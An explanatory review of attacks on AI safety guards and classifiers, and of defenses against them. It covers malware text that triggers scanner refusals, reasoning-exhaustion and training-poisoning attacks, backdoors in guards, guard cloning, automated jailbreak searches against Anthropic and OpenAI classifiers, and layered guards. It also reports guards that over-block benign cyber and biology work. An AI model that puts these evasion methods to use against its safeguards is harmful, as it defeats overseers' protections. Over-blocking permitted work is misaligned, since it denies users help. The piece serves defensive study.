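Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defenses, one of which randomly perturbs the prompt. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time, and with the defenses in place the guard caught under 30% of harmful prompts and blocked over 10% of harmless ones. Protecting the template is more practical than using these defenses. A service could also check the template and the user's text separately to see which one caused the block. The template attack has worked only in experiments, and someone who can edit files on a victim's computer could do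 worse damage. The main reason an attacker might choose it is that the service appears to be at fault.

### Malware that tries to get itself refused

Attackers have already used a simpler version of this trick. Many software teams have a language model inspect unfamiliar code packages before installing them. In June 2026 the security company JFrog found a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through such packages. The sample opened with a passage resembling a request about classified weapons documents. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the passage was meant to make the scanner refuse to read the file. More familiar tricks try to make the scanner judge the code safe, like the comments described in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), which present themselves as safety notices to AI models.

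Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's guard blocked the analysis in every setup, while Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted passage and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the target model had often begun to describe the malware correctly before the guard erased its answer. These tests show that the trick can work, but they did not measure how many real scanners it fooled.

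The danger comes mainly from software that treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending refused files to other tools or to a person, and treating text written to manipulate a scanner as suspicious in itself. Conventional checks for known patterns or unusual behavior still work, according to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).

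An attacker can also stop an AI agent by planting text that triggers a refusal. Anthropic publishes a test string that makes Claude refuse, so that developers can check how their software handles refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) reports that someone put this string on a Wikipedia talk page that an agent read on a schedule, and that every visit ended the agent's session. This is a single first-person account, but the attacker only needs to be able to edit a page the agent reads. An agent that skipped the page after a refusal could carry on with its other work.

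### Trapping a guard in its own reasoning

Some newer guards write out an analysis before giving a verdict. They are especially common with AI agents, where a guard may have to approve each action before the agent takes it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text in a web page or document can keep such a guard reasoning for a very long time. The text imitates the guard's own method by including categories of risk to list and evidence to weigh, so the guard processes it as part of its analysis. Six earlier attacks that tried to exhaust models, some by giving them unrelated puzzles, made guards write at most 20% more.

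The team developed its texts on one open guard and tried them on eight other models acting as guards, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The texts made the guards write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 times the normal time for a desktop agent, 36 for a coding agent, 131 for a web agent and 148 for a multi-agent system. At 148 times, a two-second check would take about five minutes. When agents share a guard, one poisoned document can delay all of them.

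When a guard reaches a limit on how much it can write, the system must either allow the action, which lets the attacker bypass the guard, or block it, which lets the attacker stop legitimate work. More capable guards sometimes reasoned for even longer because they followed the planted structure more faithfully. A guard that outputs only a score has no written analysis to prolong, so it could serve as the fallback, though it would miss some of what a reasoning guard catches. Giving each agent its own share of the guard's computing time would also keep one document from stalling the other agents. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the attack in experiments, not in live incidents.

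### Guards that answer the question

Developers often build guards by further training a chat model, and the guard can revert to writing a substantive reply instead of a classification. Young found that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some replies contained the harmful material the guards were supposed to block, such as scripts for manipulating people or disinformation articles. Young counted these cases with a program that looked for long, conversational responses, and checked only a sample by hand.

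Young argues that this failure turns a defensive tool into a source of harmful content. That would be true if the service displayed the guard's output, but a normal pipeline reads only the label and discards the rest. Young limited each response to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room for detail.

For most services, the more serious problem is what the software does when it can't find a label. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which implies that the remaining 38% or so received no usable label, perhaps because the guard answered them. Blocking all unlabelled prompts would have stopped about 87% of harmful prompts, compared with about 50% if the service had let them through. It would also have raised the share of harmless prompts refused from about 26% to 34%.

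Developers can prevent most of this by restricting the guard's output to the permitted labels, or by reading the probabilities of those labels, as Llama Guard 3's users can. Either method prevents conversational replies, but text in the prompt can still influence the label. The failure has appeared in tests of open guards, and Young did not test commercial services.

### Poisoning a guard's training

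Companies retrain guards as new jailbreaks appear, and attackers can use this retraining to influence the guards. In a method called Rapid Response, a language model writes many variations of each new jailbreak, and the company trains the guard on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method. It found that an attacker can submit a jailbreak containing a hidden prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variations. The jailbreak works normally when someone tests it, but the injection makes the model write examples chosen by the attacker, which then enter the guard's training data labeled as harmful.

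The team simulated this with Llama Guard 4 as the guard and Gemini models writing the variations. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless conversations. Because each submitted jailbreak produced about three examples, the attacker needed only 18 submissions to poison 1% of the data.

If the attacker's examples are ordinary requests of one kind, the guard learns to block that kind of request. These are the results with 1% of the data poisoned:

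| Requests the attacker targeted | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions in JSON, a common data format | 100% |
| Questions about professional law | 98% |
| Questions about econometrics | 96% |
| Questions about high school biology | 47% |

Without poisoning, the guard blocked almost none of these. In the attacks on academic subjects, the poisoned guard wrongly blocked an average of only 4.7% of questions on other subjects. Such a narrow attack is hard to notice because, if the targeted subject makes up 0.1% of traffic, blocking all of it raises the overall false positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A company could catch the problem by testing each retrained guard on harmless requests grouped by subject and format.

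The attacker can also create a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the guard pass harmful requests. This is harder because the attacker can add only examples labeled harmful. Huang and colleagues got around this by taking harmless requests that mention a chosen concept, removing the concept, and getting the altered versions into the training data. Suppose the training data contains 30 harmless requests that mention a certain image generator and 60 similar requests that don't mention it and are labeled harmful. For requests of this type, the mention perfectly predicts the label, so the guard may learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

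After an attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, the guard missed 96% of plainly harmful requests that included an added phrase about an image generator. It missed 98% when the phrase named a tool that had never appeared in the poisoned examples, so it had learned more than a fixed string. When the concept was Harry Potter, the guard missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned guard. These figures measure only how often requests got past the guard.

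Screening submissions for injections helps. A language model used for this missed about 10% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4% of the ordinary ones. If a company discarded every flagged submission, the attacker would need about 175 submissions instead of 18, which would be easier to notice. Using the injection-resistant model MetaSecAlign to write the variations reduced wrongly blocked law questions from 98% to zero. But the attacker used fixed templates, and Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign with adaptive attacks. The poisoning has been demonstrated only in simulation. Before publishing, the team informed the companies it thought might be affected.

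A larger training set may not make poisoning harder. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that for language models in general, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Zhang and colleagues needed only ten poisoned fine-tuning examples to make GPT-3.5 refuse harmless requests 57% of the time, and 20 examples with a hidden trigger raised the rate to 78%. The rates for GPT-4o were much lower, at 2% and 13%.

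A business that downloads a guard also has to trust whoever trained it. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike described a two-stage method for detecting backdoors before deployment. LoRA is a popular way to adapt a model by training a small set of additional weights, which developers can share separately from the model.

### What refusals give away

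A guard that blocks dangerous material also reveals which material it classifies as dangerous. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, applies this idea to software security under the name Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. Guardrails exist partly to keep models from helping attackers, so what they block can show defenders where to investigate. For instance, if a model answers questions about most of a program but its guard blocks questions about one file, that file may deserve a closer look. Attackers with access to the same code and model could look for the same signs.

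A refusal by itself is weak evidence that a file is flawed. In an invented example, 1% of files contain a serious flaw, and the guard blocks questions about 60% of the flawed files and 6% of the sound ones. A block then raises the chance that a file is flawed from 1% to about 9%. That helps an analyst decide where to look first, but about ten out of eleven blocked files would still be sound.

Real refusals can also be inconsistent. oracore.dev's *Project Glasswing shows Mythos can chain bugs* describes Cloudflare's experience with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws. The model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. These refusals came from the model itself, and Cloudflare argues that such models need additional safeguards before general release. Guards may be more consistent,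 but the Shai-Hulud sample shows that a file's author can trigger a block deliberately. Repeating a question in different forms would filter out some of the inconsistency. A company could hide the signal by refusing all questions about vulnerabilities, but that would deny help to the people fixing them.

An attacker who collects enough answers and refusals from a guarded system can train a copy of its guard, as DualBreach did with its proxies. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* reports copying the safety behavior of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 each in API fees, using Llama 3.1 8B as the copy. The attack uses only each system's final output, so it copies the target model's own refusals together with any guard's decisions.

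The paper's main result, a match of over 92% with each system's rules, comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values, which an ordinary chat model might answer well without copying anything. On jailbreak prompts, the copies were more permissive than the originals. GPT-4o rated the average toxicity of ChatGPT's responses at 0.17 and its copy's at 0.375, though the scores for DeepSeek and its copy were closer, at 0.45 and 0.48. The copies also distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy, but this test did not measure whether they made the same mistakes as the originals, which is what an attacker needs.

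The paper suggests watching for suspicious sequences of queries, giving less informative refusals and changing the guard's rules over time, but it did not test them. Detecting a guard takes far less effort than copying one. The security company Mindgard and Lancaster University needed only 40 prompts to tell whether a system had a guard, and were right for all 162 configurations they tested. Their method also identifies which categories of content the guard is meant to detect, so an attacker knows what kind of proxy to build.

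## How have the classifiers on deployed frontier models held up?

Researchers tried most of the attacks described so far on open models or on pipelines they had built themselves. Commercial guards are harder to study because outsiders cannot inspect them and a company can change them at any time. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest public record. The company introduced them in early 2025 and rebuilt them within a year. OpenAI's guards for GPT-5 and its successors have a shorter public record.

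Both companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that draw detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed the first version at Anthropic, argue that an untrained person needs correct help at nearly every step and cannot check the answers. Suppose a process has ten steps and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the rate they assume for the best attacker in their first test. The chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This exaggerates the protection, because a real attacker could fill some gaps from other sources, but it explains why the tests below count jailbreaks that answer a whole list of questions.

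### Training a guard from written rules

The training starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the guard should allow and what it should block. In the chemistry version, explaining high school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The list of permitted topics is there to keep the guard from treating all chemistry as suspicious. Anthropic then produces the training data in four steps:

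1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated rewriting turns these into many variants, including translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors, which helps reduce false alarms.

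The company can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new data, without collecting real examples of people seeking weapons.

The first version had an input classifier and a streaming output classifier. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities, the estimate used in training is

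$$
p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau) .
$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, each token's score counts by itself, which makes learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches the deployed service, where one high score ends the answer.

### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about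 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success was weak evidence that a usable guard would withstand similar attacks.

The most successful entries mainly exploited the grading program. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got very long answers that happened to match many items on the grader's checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug in the service, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

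The next version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller guards trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the guards and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

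The test included 5,681 prompts built from tricks left out of the training data, so the guards had not simply memorized the attacks. But the test was static, and the team had used its jailbreak collection when choosing the thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the result.

A public challenge in February 2025 let attackers adapt their methods. Over a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the guarded model and spent about 3,700 hours on eight chemical-weapons questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic counts one of the four methods as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline because the participant who found it had to supply parts of the last answer. The successful participants used ciphers, role-play, code words and prompt injection.

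The challenge was easier than real misuse in some ways. A grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. On the other hand, the contest was short and its top prizes were only $10,000 and $20,000. Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak, so the failure of hundreds of participants is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

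### Two weaknesses in the first version

Cunningham and colleagues' account of the second version describes two ways around the classifiers that further testing at Anthropic exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces, such as parts of a computer program, and has the target model reassemble it. The input classifier detects nothing objectionable in any single piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the target model disguises its answer with code words or riddles that the output classifier cannot interpret without the prompt.

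These disguises also made the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Two attacks that combined both tricks lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the expertise that an attacker would want. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

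The team responded by switching to a single transcript classifier, with another classifier that uses less compute running first. They finally replaced the one that runs first with an activation probe.

### A probe on every exchange

In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a transcript classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The final score combines both models' raw scores:

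$$
z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}} .
$$

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, or a 66% probability of harm. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a slightly high probe score, but it can't easily outweigh a very high one.

The probe takes almost no compute to run. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

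Training a probe to work in real time is awkward, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token by

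$$
w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}} ,
$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is a constant, which they set to 1. Take three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3. The third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily punishes any single confident alarm.

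The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts had not been used as training data. It missed about 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The two worked better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) adds that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but these 7,000 attacks did not target the probe. JBShield, another detector that uses internal representations, failed against half of attacks once researchers searched for ways around it.

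### What the second version improved

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
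|---|---|---|---|
| First version (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Transcript classifier alone | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then transcript classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then transcript classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4. The share would probably be higher for a model that takes less computation to run.

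The new design refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a first-generation system with newer thresholds. The two intermediate systems refused even less. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, but that figure compares the new design with the 0.38% from the 2025 study. The 0.05% includes requests that the guard was right to refuse, so the false positive rate may be lower.

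The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not yield answers to all eight questions. If that system were as weak as the first version, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The four tests also used different target models, and the questions and prizes changed partway through.

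No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, the one with two classifiers. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The UK AI Security Institute's attack

In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. OpenAI's pipeline also works in stages. A fast model first detects only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second model that uses more compute then checks those that do. AISI had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, according to OpenAI.

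Davies and colleagues, who developed the attack, could see only whether the service had flagged each request. They tested the attack on long questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. Each answer was scored against a checklist of technical details, and every score was zero without the attack.

| Guard | Queries used in the search | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 attempts |
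|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | The same search | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages leave out attempts that produced no text, so they overstate what a typical attempt yields. The last column is more relevant to a patient attacker, who can try 50 times and keep the best answer. The two companies' results are not directly comparable because AISI used somewhat different questions for each.

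The guards did make the search much longer. The team needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to break a simple classifier that it made by prompting a small OpenAI model, less than a twentieth of the number needed to break the commercial guards. The search against Anthropic's classifiers used about twice as many queries as all 339 people in the public challenge combined.

The low price also excludes the months it took to develop the method. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The attack used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it targeted only the guards. To get past the target models' own refusals, the team used a simple human-written jailbreak, which AISI describes as much easier to find.

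AISI tested the classifiers that were live on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began a trial of its new probe-based production system on real traffic four days later, so AISI probably did not attack that system. It might have been harder to beat, but AISI's method doesn't depend on a particular flaw that a company can patch. Both companies reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures before AISI published it.

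### Looking across many requests

An attacker whose search succeeds has a prompt that the guard rates as harmless, and can use it from a new account without setting off any alarm if the guard judges each exchange alone. The search itself is easier to notice, so Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring.

A rough calculation shows how conspicuous such a search is. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a typical account that sends 1,000 requests gets 0.5 flags on average. Suppose the guard flags half of the 660,000 queries in a search, and the company suspends an account after ten flags. The attacker would then need about 33,000 accounts. An attacker could buy or steal that many, but doing so costs far more than $330 and creates other patterns that a company can look for, such as shared payment details.

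Counting flags is crude because some users trigger more false alarms than others. A toxicologist whose questions set off the guard 2% of the time would reach ten flags after about 500 requests. Comparing each user's requests with one another should help, since the toxicologist asks about many different things while an automated search sends thousands of near-copies.

Monitoring could miss several kinds of attack besides those developed on a proxy, like the transferred version of STACK. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak needs only a few queries. A skilled person may need far fewer attempts than a program does, and can spread them over weeks. If the analysis runs after the model has answered, the company may ban the account too late to keep the answers from the attacker.

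It also requires the company to keep records. Customers who handle confidential material often want a provider to delete their data immediately, which would leave nothing to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires anyone using Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to accept 30 days of data retention, though a slow enough search could take longer than that.

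OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that take better account of context from earlier conversations. According to the model's system card, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker's early failures can therefore make later attempts harder, unless the attacker changes accounts.

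### Guards on the models of 2026

As models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws, both companies extended their guards to cyberattacks. This is harder than blocking questions about nerve agents, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI added activation probes for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6. Fable 5 has separate cyber classifiers, which send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

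The Fable 5 system card reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, a model of the same generation without these safeguards, does far better. So the classifiers catch most openly stated cyber work, but the comparison does not measure how they handle disguised requests.

Part of this coverage comes from blocking a lot of harmless work. In its description of the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign tasks such as debugging. The guards are meant to block the first two, but they also block much of the third and some of the fourth because Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than it had for earlier models. Mowshowitz found the range of biology questions that trigger the switch to Opus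 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. By September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reported that the model had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5 did.

These stricter settings make it hard to attribute better results to better design alone. The January system's 0.05% refusal rate applies to weapons questions on Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't measure how often Fable's cyber guards interrupt a security engineer.

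Outside tests show a large gap between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, trying to make them help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts. Both of the models that withstood them have dedicated classifiers that their developers describe publicly. But FAR.AI relied on known tricks, so these two models might not withstand a search like AISI's. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the guards, because the four models differ in safety training too, and a company may run filters it does not describe.

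Safety training accounts for some of the recent progress. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new ways of training the target model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each new model with private sets of attacks. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rate on Gemini was 6.2%. If attempts were independent, ten attempts in the chemical test would produce at least one success about 13% of the time on Astra and 44% on Gemini. These figures count breaks on individual requests, which are much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

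UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the more resistant one. The report also says that AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Companies keep paying outsiders to look for more. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

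Because every system can be broken to some degree, developers have begun to grade jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar common scale, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

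Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but critical is the highest level on its scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less severe ones. A jailbreak's level also depends on whether other tools can already do what it enables. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, that jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the guard would have failed in the same way.

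## Do several guards protect better than one?

Suppose a pipeline has three guards that each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past all three $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the time. But if half of each guard's misses are attacks that the other two also miss, about 5% get through, fifty times as many. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers depends on the guards' mistakes being independent, and few people check whether they are.

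Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two guards. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of attacks that the two guards miss, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$
ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)} .
$$

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have correlation $r$, both guards miss 1% of attacks when $r = 0$, 5.5% when $r = 0.5$ and 10% when $r = 1$. The second guard is useless only when $r = 1$. At $r = 0.5$, it still stops nearly half of the attacks that the first guard misses.

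The formula describes a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can search for prompts that both guards miss. If the guards miss few of the same prompts in a test set, the search may take longer, but it could still succeed.

### What each extra guard costs

If any guard can veto a request, false alarms add up. Three guards that each independently block 1% of harmless requests together block $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. To bring the total back to 1%, the operator has to raise the thresholds until each guard blocks only about 0.33% of harmless requests, and each guard then misses more attacks. For example, each guard's miss rate might rise from 10% to 15% (these miss rates are invented).

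| Setup | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Three guards, same thresholds | 3% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Three guards, higher thresholds | 1% | 0.3% | 7.5% |

With shared misses and a fixed false positive rate, tripling the number of guards cuts missed attacks by only a quarter.

Overlap helps on harmless requests. If all three guards raise the same false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate stays at 1%. An operator therefore wants guards that agree about harmless requests but miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a guard unlike the others tends to refuse harmless requests that the others would have let through.

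Guards can also be combined without giving each one a veto. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design in which an activation probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The language model can clear uncertain prompts that the probe alone would have blocked, so adding it need not raise the false positive rate. But it never checks prompts that score below the lower threshold, so an attacker who can get the score that low only has to beat the probe.

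### Guards that make the same mistakes

Language models in general tend to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching architectures may not be enough to prevent this.

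In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A group of guards can benefit from such differences if each guard has a veto, because one correct alarm then stops an attack. But the group also blocks harmless text whenever any guard raises a false alarm, which a majority vote would often prevent.

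The DualBreach prompts show that real guards can miss the same attacks. Huang and colleagues optimized the prompts against Llama Guard 3, but on average they also got past NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails 99% of the time and a product called Guardrails AI 92% of the time. Plain versions of the same requests got past them 46% and 34% of the time, respectively. The attack's starting prompts, before any optimization against Llama Guard 3, did almost as well as the optimized ones. The guards therefore all seem vulnerable to harmless-sounding wording, which an attacker can use without studying any of them.

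Overlap might be greatest when the guard and the target are the same kind of model. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, tested this for the security company HiddenLayer, using the Guardrails framework that OpenAI released on October 6, 2025. Some of the framework's checks use a language model to judge the text. With the default settings, GPT-4.1 mini classified a known jailbreak as an attack with 95% confidence, and the framework blocked it. When the researchers added text aimed at the judge, its confidence fell just below the 70% threshold, and the target model gave the harmful answer. A similar change got a prompt injection on a web page past a separate check on the model's tool use.

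McCauley and Schulz conclude that one attack can compromise both models when the same type of model writes and checks the answers. But the judge failed because it followed instructions in the text it was judging, and a judge from another company might do the same. McCauley and Schulz didn't test a different judge, and they showed that the attack can work but didn't measure how often it does. They also don't report running the separate moderation check that OpenAI suggests for openly harmful requests.

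HiddenLayer reports that an attack called EchoGram uses certain token sequences to reverse the verdicts of both ordinary classifiers and language-model judges. It blames this weakness on the guards' similar training. The same method can flood a system with false alarms, so adding a guard of the other type could make that problem worse.

### The same guard at both ends

Many pipelines use one guard to check both the prompt and the answer. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the second check adds, using jailbreak prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model.

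| Guard | Prompts missed at the input | Share of those caught at the output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Llama Guard 4 caught 59% of the attacks when it read the prompts, but only 14% of the rest when it read the answers. Those answers may have been hard to recognize as harmful. AutoDefense, a group of language models that reads only answers, caught 47% of the full set, but that set included attacks an input guard would have stopped. Whatever the reason for Llama Guard 4's lower rate on answers, a company that assumed the two checks were independent would greatly overestimate its protection.

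### Combinations under attack

Researchers tested combined defenses for image classifiers long before language models had guards. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors so that any one could reject a picture. One examined the picture itself, another the classifier's inner layers, and a density detector checked whether the classifier's final internal representation looked unusual. The attacker knew how all three worked. The researchers took the highest of the three scores and applied the merged-network attack that Carlini and Wagner had used on single detectors.

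The attack fooled the classifier and all three detectors at once. The change it had to make to each picture rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with them, but it was still too small to see. The table shows how often pictures made to fool one detector also fooled the others.

| Pictures made to fool | Fooled picture detector | Fooled inner-layer detector | Fooled density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
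| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector added little, because most pictures that fooled either of the other detectors also fooled it. The picture and inner-layer detectors overlapped less, and only about half of the pictures made to fool one also fooled the other. But the attacker searched for pictures that fooled both, so the pair protected less well than a fixed test would have suggested.

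Warren He and colleagues also attacked a defense whose two parts were meant to cover each other's weaknesses. One part removed small changes to many pixels, and the other removed large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, the attacker had to change the picture 23% more to fool the combination than to fool the stronger part alone. On color photographs, the combination was easier to fool than the stronger part alone.

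Extra guards may make attacks harder when the input is text. Words can't be changed imperceptibly the way pixels can, and in STACK the strings that got past the guards also distracted the target model.

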